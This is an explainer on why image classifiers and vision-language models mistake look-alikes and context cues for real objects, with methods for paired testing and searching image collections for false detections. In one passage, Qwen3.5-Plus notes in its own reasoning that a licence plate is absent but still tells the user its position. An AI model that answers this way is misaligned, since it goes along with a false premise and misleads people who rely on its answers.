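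A mathematical analysis of a simple two-layer network gives a formula for the trade-off between a feature's strength and its reliability. Let a be the feature's strength and μ the distance of each category's average from the dividing line, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Features that are right 90 and 85 per cent of the time have μ values of 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once it is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, and this figure is not a prediction for a real detector.

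The effect also appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues used images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was less reliable. They also trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds shown in the wrong setting.

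Availability and predictivity are not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learned a shortcut more easily when it matched the correct label more often. This suggests that the gate detector could easily learn wheels as a shortcut, because they match the label in every training picture.

Background can become a context cue in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A cycle lane might also trigger the label "cyclist", and a garden feeder the label "bird".

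### How a fixed list makes it worse

Softmax converts a classifier's scores for a fixed list of categories into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose the categories are "car, truck, bicycle, bus" and a shopping cart gets low scores for all of them, −3, −4, −4.5 and −5. A separate logistic function for each category would give "car" a probability of 0.05, and the detector would report nothing. Softmax gives "car" 0.58, and would still do so if all four scores were 5 points higher. A poor match to every category can therefore produce the same probabilities as a good match to several.

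Training on such a list does not correct this, because every training picture belongs to a listed category. The network has to learn what distinguishes cars from trucks, bicycles and buses, but not what distinguishes cars from everything else. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, and note that many other images, some resembling white noise, get the same label. An extra category for "none of these" can help. If that category scored 0 for the cart, "car" would fall to 0.05 and "none of these" would get 0.92. But the extra category will only score high on carts if its training pictures include carts or something similar.

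The length of the list of categories can change the same network's answer to the same picture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. When the networks could choose from their full list of categories, they named the shape correctly in 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent. When the team restricted the choice to a preselected set, the figures rose to 20 per cent for shape and 30 per cent for texture, because lower-ranked answers moved up to replace the excluded ones. The list in that test included a correct answer, but the cart has no correct category on its list, so any category that moves to the top is wrong.

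### What captions teach

A model such as CLIP learns from captions instead of category labels, and people write captions for other people. A parent who posts a photograph of a toy car may write "Leo's new car", because anyone can see it is a toy. A photograph of a bicycle leaning against a wall may have the caption "Cycling by the canal today". Training then moves the toy's embedding towards text about cars and the bicycle's towards text about cycling.

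Comparing each picture with other captions does not necessarily undo this. During training, the model has to pick out each picture's own caption from a batch. Suppose the picture of the toy has a similarity of 0.27 with its caption, "Leo's new car", and 0.15 with "Lasagne for six". With a multiplier of 100, the correct caption already has a probability above 0.9999, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this pair. If the batch also contains "Our new car", with a similarity of 0.26, the probability of the correct caption falls to 0.73. Distinguishing toys from real cars would now help the model, but only if their captions are worded differently in some consistent way.

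Training leads a classifier to accept look-alikes to an extent that depends on how often captions leave out words such as "toy" and "parked", which someone would have to count. Many captions include them, and Cohen and colleagues got better results with a pair of prompts than with one, which suggests that the models they tested had learned something about the difference these words mark.

### Texture, shape and parts

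Researchers partly disagree about which visible features networks use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) 1,280 pictures made so that shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18.

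The team then trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which a program had replaced the original textures with the styles of random paintings. The retrained network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. Its design was the same, so the earlier preference must have come largely from the training pictures. In an interview for The Register's *Object-recognition AI*, Robert Geirhos suggested that a tyre pattern might be the easiest way for a network to recognise a car, since the car's shape is much bigger and changes with the viewpoint.

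ImageNet's labels allow this kind of solution. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9 per cent for the full ResNet-50. When they trained and tested both networks on the painted version, the figures were 10.0 per cent for the patch network and 79.0 per cent for ResNet-50.

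Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that in the conflicting pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" often included pieces of shape. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

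In their own experiment, they removed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt the shape of parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

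| | Overall shape disrupted | Shape of parts disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on the shape of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance. But they found that networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

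Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. They measured damage by how well simple hand-designed features separated the categories after each alteration. They defined it as 1 − J(altered)/J(original), where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which reduces texture, than from warping, which distorts shape.

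The findings of 2018 and 2025 are compatible, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still recognize objects without texture when their shape is intact. The disagreement between Burgert and Jiang is harder to resolve, because both teams studied how much accuracy depends on each kind of information. However, they altered the images differently. Burgert's team found that the kind of blur Jiang's team used removes more texture than Burgert's smoothing filter, but also more shape, so some of the accuracy lost to blurring may be due to lost shape.

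Kim and colleagues question the use of pictures whose shape and texture conflict, because many are hard even for people to recognise. They made a new set with separate pictures for shape and texture, and checked where the correct answer ranked among all the categories. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 with the new set and 0.77 with the old one. The claim that CNNs generally prefer texture now looks too strong, though the evidence that they can classify many pictures from small pieces remains sound.

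None of these experiments used shopping carts or parked bicycles. A wheel is a part with a distinctive shape and a tyre has a distinctive texture, so a detector that relies on either could accept the cart. A detector that relied on overall shape would probably be better at rejecting the cart, but it would be no better at rejecting the parked bicycle, which has the same shape as any other bicycle.

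### What more data and larger models change

Many of these networks are small by current standards, and more data and larger models do seem to help with the choice of visible features. CLIP was close to people in every column of Burgert and colleagues' table, and Kim and colleagues found that two families of models with very large training sets, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, relied mainly on shape. These models also differ from ResNet-50 in design and training method, which could also explain the results. Modern training raised ResNet-50 from 27.6 to 61.8 per cent in the hardest test without adding any weights.

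A larger collection is also more likely to contain look-alikes. If one gate picture in 50,000 shows a cart, a set of 10,000 will probably have none, and a set of 10 million will have about 200. With correct labels, those 200 are near-miss negatives, but they are still a tiny share of the set. If the detector gives every cart an output of 0.95, the carts add only 0.00006 to the average loss, so getting them right would barely reduce it.

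Adding training pictures does not help when their labels follow the wrong rule. If the new pictures come from a source where handcarts are labeled as vehicles, or have captions that label toys as cars, they will make the error more consistent. A larger model does not reduce the number of rules that fit the labels either. It has more weights to adjust, so it can usually fit them in more ways, and which rule it learns still depends on its design, its training method and chance.

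Users of large vision-language models can get around the labels by writing the membership rule into the question. The model still has to apply the rule correctly, and in the test by Vats and colleagues, the full guidelines alone barely improved Gemini 2.5's score.

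## Testing with real objects and their look-alikes

Two classifiers that have learned different rules can give the same label to every picture in their training set. To find out which rule a classifier follows, testers have to run it on objects that the rules would label differently. A paired test uses a set of instances and a set of look-alikes for each category. At the car-park gate, the instances would be vehicles arriving to park, and the look-alikes would be shopping carts, prams and wheeled bins.

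### Building the pairs

The two sets should differ in the condition being tested and, as far as possible, in nothing else. If every car in the test stands on asphalt in daylight and every cart stands on a pale supermarket floor, a detector that responds to asphalt would pass the test and then fail at the gate, where the carts are on asphalt too. The tester should therefore photograph both cars and carts in each setting and vary colour and material within both sets, for example by including some red plastic carts and some silver cars.

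Testers can make the most closely matched pairs when membership in a category depends on an object's state. For example, they can photograph a bicycle on the same street while someone rides it, while that person pushes it, and while it leans against a railing by itself. Because the bicycle and the street stay the same, a change in the label must come from the person.

Software can help check how well the pairs match. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests vision-language models with pairs of similar images that require different answers, and reports three measures of similarity. The CLIP embeddings of the paired images had an average similarity of 0.95. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.86. LPIPS, a distance between network features that is 0 for identical images, averaged 0.14. CLIP similarity is a poor way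 to select pairs for testing CLIP itself, because it favours pairs that CLIP has trouble separating.

An easy way to check whether the backgrounds contain clues to which pictures show real objects and which show look-alikes is to cover every object with a grey box and train a small classifier on what remains. If it can still distinguish the two sets on new pictures, the backgrounds contain such clues.

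Testers should separately report the share of real objects that the classifier misses and the share of look-alikes that it accepts. On a test with 100 cars and 20 carts, a classifier that labels everything a vehicle is 83 per cent accurate, even though it accepts every cart.

### How many look-alikes a test needs

A detector that rejects all 20 carts in a test may still accept a good many at the gate. If its true false-positive rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

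p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Look-alikes tested, none accepted | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of look-alikes gives nearly the same answers. If 200 carts pass the gate in a week, an error rate of 14 per cent adds 28 vehicles to the count, and a rate of 1 per cent adds two. A single error among the 300 look-alikes raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, so keeping the bound at 1 per cent with one error requires about 470 look-alikes.

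The formula is valid only if the pictures are independent, and 300 frames of one cart are closer to one observation than to 300. The bound also applies only to the mixture of look-alikes in the test. If the test has 20 pictures of each of 15 kinds of look-alike and the classifier makes no errors, the bound is 1 per cent for the whole mixture but 14 per cent for any single kind, such as prams.

### Toys, statues and chance resemblances

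Cohen and colleagues built their dataset, RoLA ("Real or Lookalike"), as a paired test. Twelve of its 16 categories are animals, and the others are bikes, cars, houses and aeroplanes. The team varied material, colour, texture, viewpoint and lighting. The alligator statues, for example, come in several colours and finishes, so no single colour identifies a statue. They don't list background among the things they varied, which may matter because a toy rhino is much more likely than a real one to be on a table.

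RoLA's look-alikes belong to two of the five kinds of non-instance described earlier: chance resemblances, and depictions or replicas. The dataset has no examples of the other three, which are context without the object (such as an empty parking bay), objects with another function (a shopping cart) and objects in the wrong state (a parked bicycle).

The team's best pair of prompts reached 81 per cent accuracy, but this result depended heavily on the wording. When they changed the look-alike prompt to "A photo of a {object} pareidolia", using the technical term for seeing a familiar form in a random pattern, accuracy fell to 59 per cent.

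The team then tried to separate the pictures without using any words. For each category i, they averaged the CLIP embeddings of the look-alikes and of the real things, and took the difference:

dᵢ = mean(look-alikes in i) − mean(real things in i)

To test category k, they averaged these differences over the other categories:

Dₖ = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ dᵢ, summed over every i except k

There are K = 16 categories. The program takes the dot product of a picture's embedding e and this direction, s = e · Dₖ, and labels the picture a look-alike if s reaches a threshold.

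Suppose, as an invented example, that each embedding has only two numbers. Real dogs average (0.2, 0.1) and toy dogs (0.1, 0.5), so their difference is (−0.1, 0.4). Real horses average (0.3, 0.2) and statues of horses (0.2, 0.4), a difference of (−0.1, 0.2). The average of the two differences is (−0.1, 0.3). A real car at (0.8, 0.2) has a score of −0.02, and a toy car at (0.7, 0.6) has a score of 0.11. A threshold of 0.05 separates the two cars, even though the average difference was calculated without any cars.

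The direction alone reached 88 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also combined the direction with the prompts by replacing a prompt's embedding with a weighted sum of that embedding and the direction.

| Method | Best accuracy on RoLA |
|---|---:|
| One prompt with a threshold | 69% |
| Pair of prompts | 81% |
| Direction alone | 88% |
| Pair of prompts with direction | 94% |
| One prompt with direction | about 95% |

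These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best result among the thresholds, step sizes (the weight on the direction) and wordings that the team tried. The team does not describe choosing these settings on separate pictures for this part of the work. The step size for the best original pair appears as 0.4 in one table and 0.04 in another. The model, CLIP ViT-B/32, is one of the smaller versions from 2021 and turns each image into 512 numbers, so the figures don't show what a current model can do.

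The paper gives only overall accuracy, which leaves a wide range of possible error rates. With 700 look-alikes and 500 real things, an accuracy of 81 per cent means 228 errors. If all the errors were on look-alikes, the program accepted 33 per cent of them and missed no real things. If all the errors were on real things, it missed 46 per cent of them and accepted no look-alikes. In the car park, the program would overcount cars in the first case and miss nearly half of them in the second.

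It is also unclear what the direction represents. It works even when the category under test is left out, so it is not specific to dogs or cars, but it could reflect a style of photography common to all the look-alikes, such as a plain studio background. A second experiment gives some reassurance, because it shows that the direction also works on pictures the team did not select. The team used it to search Conceptual 12M, a large collection of captioned web images, and asked crowd workers to judge the top five results for each category. The share judged correct rose from 66 to 83 per cent with the prompt "a photo of a real {object}", and from 46 to 60 per cent with "an image of an object that looks like a {object}". The direction thus works less well for finding look-alikes than for finding real things.

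### Asking about an object that is not there

In RoLA the program has to decide whether the main object is real, but someone using a vision-language model as a classifier is more likely to ask whether a named object is in the picture. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question in *PVFH-Bench*, using 258 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph came with two object names, one for something in the picture and one for a similar-looking thing that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They asked ten models four questions about each photograph.

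| Question | Correct response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 78% |
| Where is some other absent object? | It is not there | 73% |
| Where is the magazine? | It is not there | 44% |

The first two rows are a paired test and correspond to a recall of 97 per cent and a false-positive rate of 22 per cent. The averages include five of the models twice, because the team ran them with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). Counting each model once, without reasoning, gives averages of 97 and 76 per cent for the two rows. On the second question, the ten models ranged from 63 per cent for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to 83 per cent for Seed-2.0-Lite. With 258 photographs, each figure has a margin of about 5 points either way, so the order of the leading models means little.

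Resemblance may not explain the whole drop from 97 to 78 per cent, because the benchmark has no plain question about an absent object that resembles nothing in the picture. A model that tends to answer "Yes" would do badly on the second question whatever the object looked like. The two questions about location do have such a control, and on them resemblance lowered accuracy by 29 points. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, also found that models reported absent objects more often when similar ones were in the scene. They suggest that the models may be relying on which objects appeared together in training, in which case some of these errors come from context cues.

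The questions about location also test whether a model will correct the user, because they presuppose that the object is there. When it isn't, the model has to reject that premise to answer correctly. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. In its written reasoning, it noted that the image contained no licence plate and considered which nearby sign the user might have meant, but it still answered "to the right". This is a failure to correct the user, and counting it as a failure of recognition would point developers to the wrong problem.

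Reasoning lowered the five models' average accuracy from 61 to 40 per cent when the question presupposed the absent look-alike, and all five got worse. On the plain question, their average rose slightly, from 79 to 81 per cent. Three models improved, by 1, 9 and 23 photographs out of 258, and two got worse by 4 each. Only the 23-photograph change is clearly more than noise.

For the cyclist count, "Is someone riding a bicycle here?" is therefore a safer question than "Which lane is the cyclist in?" If the operator needs the lane, the program can ask the first question and follow with the second only if the answer is "Yes." That would probably prevent many of the errors. Wang and colleagues report that when a model with reasoning answered the presupposing question wrongly, the same model had answered the plain question about the same photograph correctly in more than two thirds of cases.

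### When a model chooses the pairs

Qwen3.5-Plus, which gave the licence plate's position, also chose the object pairs for the whole benchmark, and it has the highest overall score. Its instructions were to pair a clearly visible object with a similar one that appeared nowhere in the image, and they included "crow – raven" and "beer bottle – root beer bottle" as examples. A photograph may not show enough detail to distinguish the objects in either pair. If a bird in an image could be a crow or a raven, an answer marked as an error may be correct.

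The team checked a sample by hand and found that 113 of 114 objects listed as absent were absent. If the auditor was right, the true error rate is unlikely to exceed about 4 per cent, so wrong labels cannot account for most of the 22 per cent of false positives. But the paper mentions only one annotator, so it is unclear whether a second would also call a folded newspaper a newspaper. Labels in similar tests have needed correction. For the COCO part of the yes-or-no test by Li and colleagues, *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses a revised set with wrong labels fixed and ambiguous cases removed.

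The labels for present objects look less reliable, since the auditor accepted 41 of 43. At that rate, about 12 of the 258 would be wrong. Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning nevertheless scored 100 per cent on the question about present objects, so it answered "Yes" even where the label was doubtful. A model that chose the labels may well repeat its own mistakes when tested on them.

Choosing the pairs gave the model no visible advantage on the plain question about the absent look-alike. It ranked fourth of the ten models without reasoning and answered incorrectly for 52 photographs, even though it had proposed those objects as absent itself. Its overall lead comes from the questions about location.

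Wang and colleagues also had a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, regrade all the answers, and Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place. This checks for bias in the grading but not in the choice of pairs, because the questions were the same. A better check would be to have people, or several unrelated models, choose new pairs for the same photographs, then see whether the ranking and false-positive rates hold. Two people should label each new pair independently, with "cannot tell" as an option.

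### Cow-shaped mugs

An older experiment had results more favourable to neural networks. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used nine sets of three pictures. Each set showed an animal, an ordinary object and an object of the same type shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

They ran the 27 pictures through two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, and recorded each network's category scores before the softmax. For each pair of pictures they computed a dissimilarity, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two pictures' scores. They then compared these dissimilarities with two ideal patterns, one in which look-alikes group with objects and one in which they group with animals. VGG-19's dissimilarities correlated 0.73 with the first pattern and −0.04 with the second,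 and GoogLeNet's correlated 0.55 and −0.01. Both networks grouped the cow mug with mugs and earrings and apart from cows.

People who arranged the same pictures by similarity also mostly separated animals from objects (0.66), but their arrangements partly followed appearance (0.41). In brain scans of 16 people, however, activity in the ventral visual cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, grouped the look-alikes with the animals, even while the people were judging whether each picture showed a living animal. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded electrical brain activity and found that this response comes first, followed by weaker signals of what the object really is.

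Bracci and colleagues suggest that the networks' training explains the difference. About 60 per cent of ImageNet's categories are objects, and the training gave animals no special importance. Training a network to tell many kinds of household object apart could teach it which features identify a mug.

The experiment is a limited test of look-alikes. It measured how the networks grouped pictures, without setting a threshold or counting labels, and it used only nine look-alikes. Even comparing raw pixels linked each look-alike to its matching object rather than its matching animal, so simple similarities between the photographs may have helped the networks match a cow mug with a mug.

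Duyck, Costantino and colleagues repeated the comparison with more networks and 33 pictures of each kind in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024). The table shows how far the look-alikes were, on average, from animals and from ordinary objects, on a scale where 1 is the average distance for all pictures.

| Network | Distance from animals | Distance from objects |
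|---|---:|---:|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet with painted textures | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| AlexNet, retrained with look-alikes labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| AlexNet, retrained with look-alikes labelled as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |

Training on painted textures makes networks rely more on shape, but it hardly changed the result, so a bias toward texture does not seem to be why networks group cow mugs with mugs. CLIP placed the look-alikes midway. A program that writes captions from CLIP embeddings mentioned both an animal and an object for seven of Bracci's nine look-alikes, though it described one as a large owl sitting on a table.

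Other categories can produce the opposite result. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) used objects that happen to resemble faces and found that several vision models labeled them "Human" where people saw an animal or a cartoon.

### Information that is present but not used

A classifier can give a wrong label even though its features contain enough information for the right one. A tester can check for this by keeping the features fixed and changing only how the program turns them into an answer. Cohen and colleagues did this by replacing the prompts with a direction. The pictures and their embeddings stayed the same, but accuracy rose from 81 to 88 per cent, so CLIP's embeddings held information about real things and look-alikes that the best prompts did not extract. This fits CLIP's midway position in the table, because a cow mug can be equally far from cows and from mugs and still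 differ from both in a consistent way.

The retrained versions of AlexNet are stronger evidence. Duyck and colleagues adjusted only the last two of its eight layers, and the test pictures were new to the network. The features from the first six layers were therefore enough to group look-alikes with either animals or objects, depending on the training labels. The original AlexNet grouped them with objects because of the categories it was trained on.

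In both experiments, the extra information came out only because someone supplied labelled look-alikes, so a user with only a prompt would not have had it. The presupposing questions in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues differ because the same model often answered correctly when given just the plain question.

The gate operator could run the same kind of check by computing a direction from pictures of carts and cars, or of parked and ridden bicycles, and testing it on new pictures. If the direction separates the new pictures well, the features are adequate and the error comes from the last step, which may be easy to fix. If it doesn't, the difference may be in a more complicated combination of features, or the features may have lost it. None of these studies tested carts or parked bicycles, so it is unknown how well the method works for function and current state.

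### The strongest models of late 2026

The models in these tests are weaker than the current best, and CLIP ViT-B/32 is five years old. A brief search in October 2026 found no results for the year's strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, on RoLA, on the benchmark by Wang and colleagues or on a comparable test. Results on other visual tasks are a poor substitute because a model's scores can vary widely from one question to another. In *RealityBench* (2026), which tests how well models document physical work, GPT-6 Astra's scores on real photographs were 0.95 for one question and 0.44 and 0.42 for two others. An operator who wants to use such a model at the gate will therefore have to test it there with carts and cars.

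## Searching large image collections for false detections

A paired test can include only the look-alikes that the tester thinks of. Anyone testing the gate detector will think of shopping carts and prams, but few people would guess that a program might mistake graffiti for a freight car. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched a collection of nine million photographs and found pictures of graffiti, with no freight car in view, that four different networks all labelled "freight car".

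The simplest way to find false detections is to run the classifier on the whole collection and have a person check every picture that gets the label. This is slow because most of the labels are correct. Suppose a car detector goes through nine million photographs and labels 83,000 as cars, 2,000 of them wrongly. The person then has to check all 83,000 to find the 2,000 errors. A practical search needs some way to rank likely errors first. Neuhaus and colleagues used the classifier's own features for this, and a later method uses a second model.

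### Splitting a score into components

Neuhaus and colleagues studied networks trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They began the search with a ResNet-50, which computes 2,048 features for each picture and scores each category by a weighted sum of them. For a given category, the team listed the individual products of weight and feature, and called this list ψ. They computed ψ for every training picture of the category and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most. If some hummingbird pictures contain a bird feeder and others don't, the products that respond to feeders will tend to vary together, and one direction may capture this.

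The score s of a picture x is then a sum of one contribution per direction and a constant:

s(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + c

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

Here vₗ is direction number l, with length 1, and ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the category's training pictures. The constant c is the average score of those pictures. In a made-up example with just two products, one for the bird and one for the feeder, let the averages be 2 and 1, and let the network's own constant b be −1. If the two directions coincide with the two products, the scores are:

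| Picture | Bird product | Feeder product | α for bird | α for feeder | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average training picture | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bird without a feeder | 4 | 0 | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Feeder without a bird | 0 | 5 | −2 | +4 | 4 |

The feeder alone scores higher than the bird, and the α column shows why. Real directions combine many features, so a person has to work out what each one responds to.

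To make that easier, the team started with a plain grey image and changed it, within a fixed limit, to raise one component as far as possible. This produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network, so they used one trained to resist small changes to its input, which gives recognisable images. For each category, they generated images for the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the category with the highest confidence. If the network labels an image showing mainly a feeder as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably enough to trigger the label.

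A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten components for each category, along with each component's generated image, the five training pictures in which it was strongest, and heatmaps of the regions that affected it. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the category's object, the training pictures consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per category, or about 13 hours for all 1,000. The researcher marked 337 components, of which 322, in 233 categories, remained after a second person checked them.

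### From suspect features to photographs

A suspicious component does not prove that the classifier makes mistakes, so the team looked for real photographs that contain the feature without the object. They sorted the nine million photographs in the OpenImages collection by the strength of the component. For several categories, they went through the top 625 pictures that the first network assigned to the category and kept those that did not show the object but that three other networks labelled the same way. The number of pictures left ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car".

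A feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15 per cent. Many of the images found for "hummingbird" in OpenImages showed red flowers. The team attributes this partly to the collection, which has few hummingbird feeders, and partly to the component, whose generated image also contains red flowers. They added feeder pictures from the photo site Flickr. Some of these show bees on a feeder, and the networks still classified them as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the 1,000 categories.

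The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features. For every photograph, two people agreed that it showed the feature and not the object, and at least two of the four networks gave it the wrong label. To measure how much a network depends on a feature, Neuhaus and colleagues compare these photographs with ImageNet's test pictures of the real object. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the object gets a higher output for the category than a randomly chosen picture of the feature alone. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 categories for some of the networks they tested.

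| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 used for the search | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then the 1,000 | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L, a CLIP model | Captioned web images, then the 1,000 | 88.2% | 0.912 |
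| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 |
| BEiTV2-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.951 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with separate categories for bird feeders and flags. Networks trained on it are therefore trained to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds, which probably explains some of the improvement. Further training on the 1,000 categories usually lowered the AUC a little. The paper counts the two Swin networks among those that got worse, but in its own figures their AUCs rise from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898.

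The lowest figure cannot be compared fairly with the others. It belongs to the ResNet-50 at the top of the table, which ranked the photographs and was one of the four networks whose errors determined which ones entered the dataset. It was therefore bound to do badly, and networks that played no part in the selection have an advantage over it.

A classifier can also have a high AUC and still produce many false positives, because AUC depends only on how the outputs are ranked. If a network gives every real quill an output of 0.95 and every page of handwriting 0.80, the AUC is 1, yet with a threshold of 0.5 all the handwriting counts as quills. The ConvNeXt-L trained on ImageNet-21k and then on the 1,000 categories had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it labelled 71 per cent of the handwriting pictures "quill" (76 per cent, according to a caption in the same paper). For "puck", where the photographs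 show ice hockey players, its AUC was 0.69 and it gave every picture the wrong label. Anyone who needs a count therefore needs the false-positive rate as well as the AUC.

### Later tests of context

The networks in that table date from 2023 or earlier, and newer work has moved to vision-language models. *SpurLens* (2025) reuses the 100 categories but, instead of analysing components, uses the language model GPT-4 to suggest 32 possible context cues for each category. It then compares how often a vision-language model recognises the object in pictures where the cue is prominent and in pictures where it is weak or absent. For alligators, the largest gap was 24.7 percentage points for Llama 3.2, with lily pads as the cue, and 17.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, with water. These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the largest of 32 gaps measured on small groups of pictures. They also concern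 real alligators that the model misses. *SpurLens* measures false positives separately, using pictures from the other 99 categories.

*DO-Bench* (2026) presents several versions of the same scene, varying how strongly the surroundings suggest an object and how clearly the object is visible, and asks models whether the object is there. Larger models and better vision networks were often better at detecting the object, but the surroundings could still override what was visible. The size of this effect varied widely between model families. Upgrading a model may therefore fix errors caused by poor visual perception without fixing those caused by misleading surroundings.

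### Searching with a question and a second model

The method of Neuhaus and colleagues needs a category with its own weights and training pictures. A vision-language model that answers questions has neither. *DASH* (2025) instead looks for pictures in which such a model answers "Yes" when asked whether it can see a given object, while an object detector reports no such object. The search has four steps:

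1. Make queries that might lead to errors. In one version, a language model writes descriptions of pictures that do not contain the object but might make the model say "Yes". In the other, an image generator produces pictures for the purpose.
2. Retrieve the real photographs most similar to each query from Re-LAION, a very large collection of web images. Keep those that get a "Yes" from the model and nothing from the detector.
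3. Retrieve the nearest neighbours of the photographs kept, and apply the same two checks to them.
4. Group similar photographs into clusters. The final *DASH* supplement specifies that the program merges clusters by DreamSim distance, a learned measure of how alike two pictures look.

For the generated queries, the program adjusts the inputs of the image generator, not individual pixels, which helps to keep the pictures natural. It adjusts them to reduce a loss with two parts:

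L = −ln p(yes) − ln(1 − d)

Here p(yes) is the probability that the vision-language model answers "Yes", and d is the detector's score for the object. The first part is small when the model claims to see the object, and the second is small when the detector does not. With invented values for the question "Can you see a car?", the loss would be:

| Picture | p(yes) | d | First part | Second part | Loss |
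|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meadow | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 2.32 |
| Real car | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Empty parking bay | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Toy car | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 1.66 |

The program would move away from the meadow and the real car and towards the empty bay. A generated picture could show something no camera would ever record, so the search uses it only to find real photographs. If many similar photographs produce the same wrong answer, the error is also unlikely to be an isolated case.

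The search covered 380 object categories and three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. It found more than 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters, or about 50 images per cluster and 17 clusters per category for each model. The program kept only images that misled a model, so these totals don't measure how often the model would be wrong on ordinary photographs.

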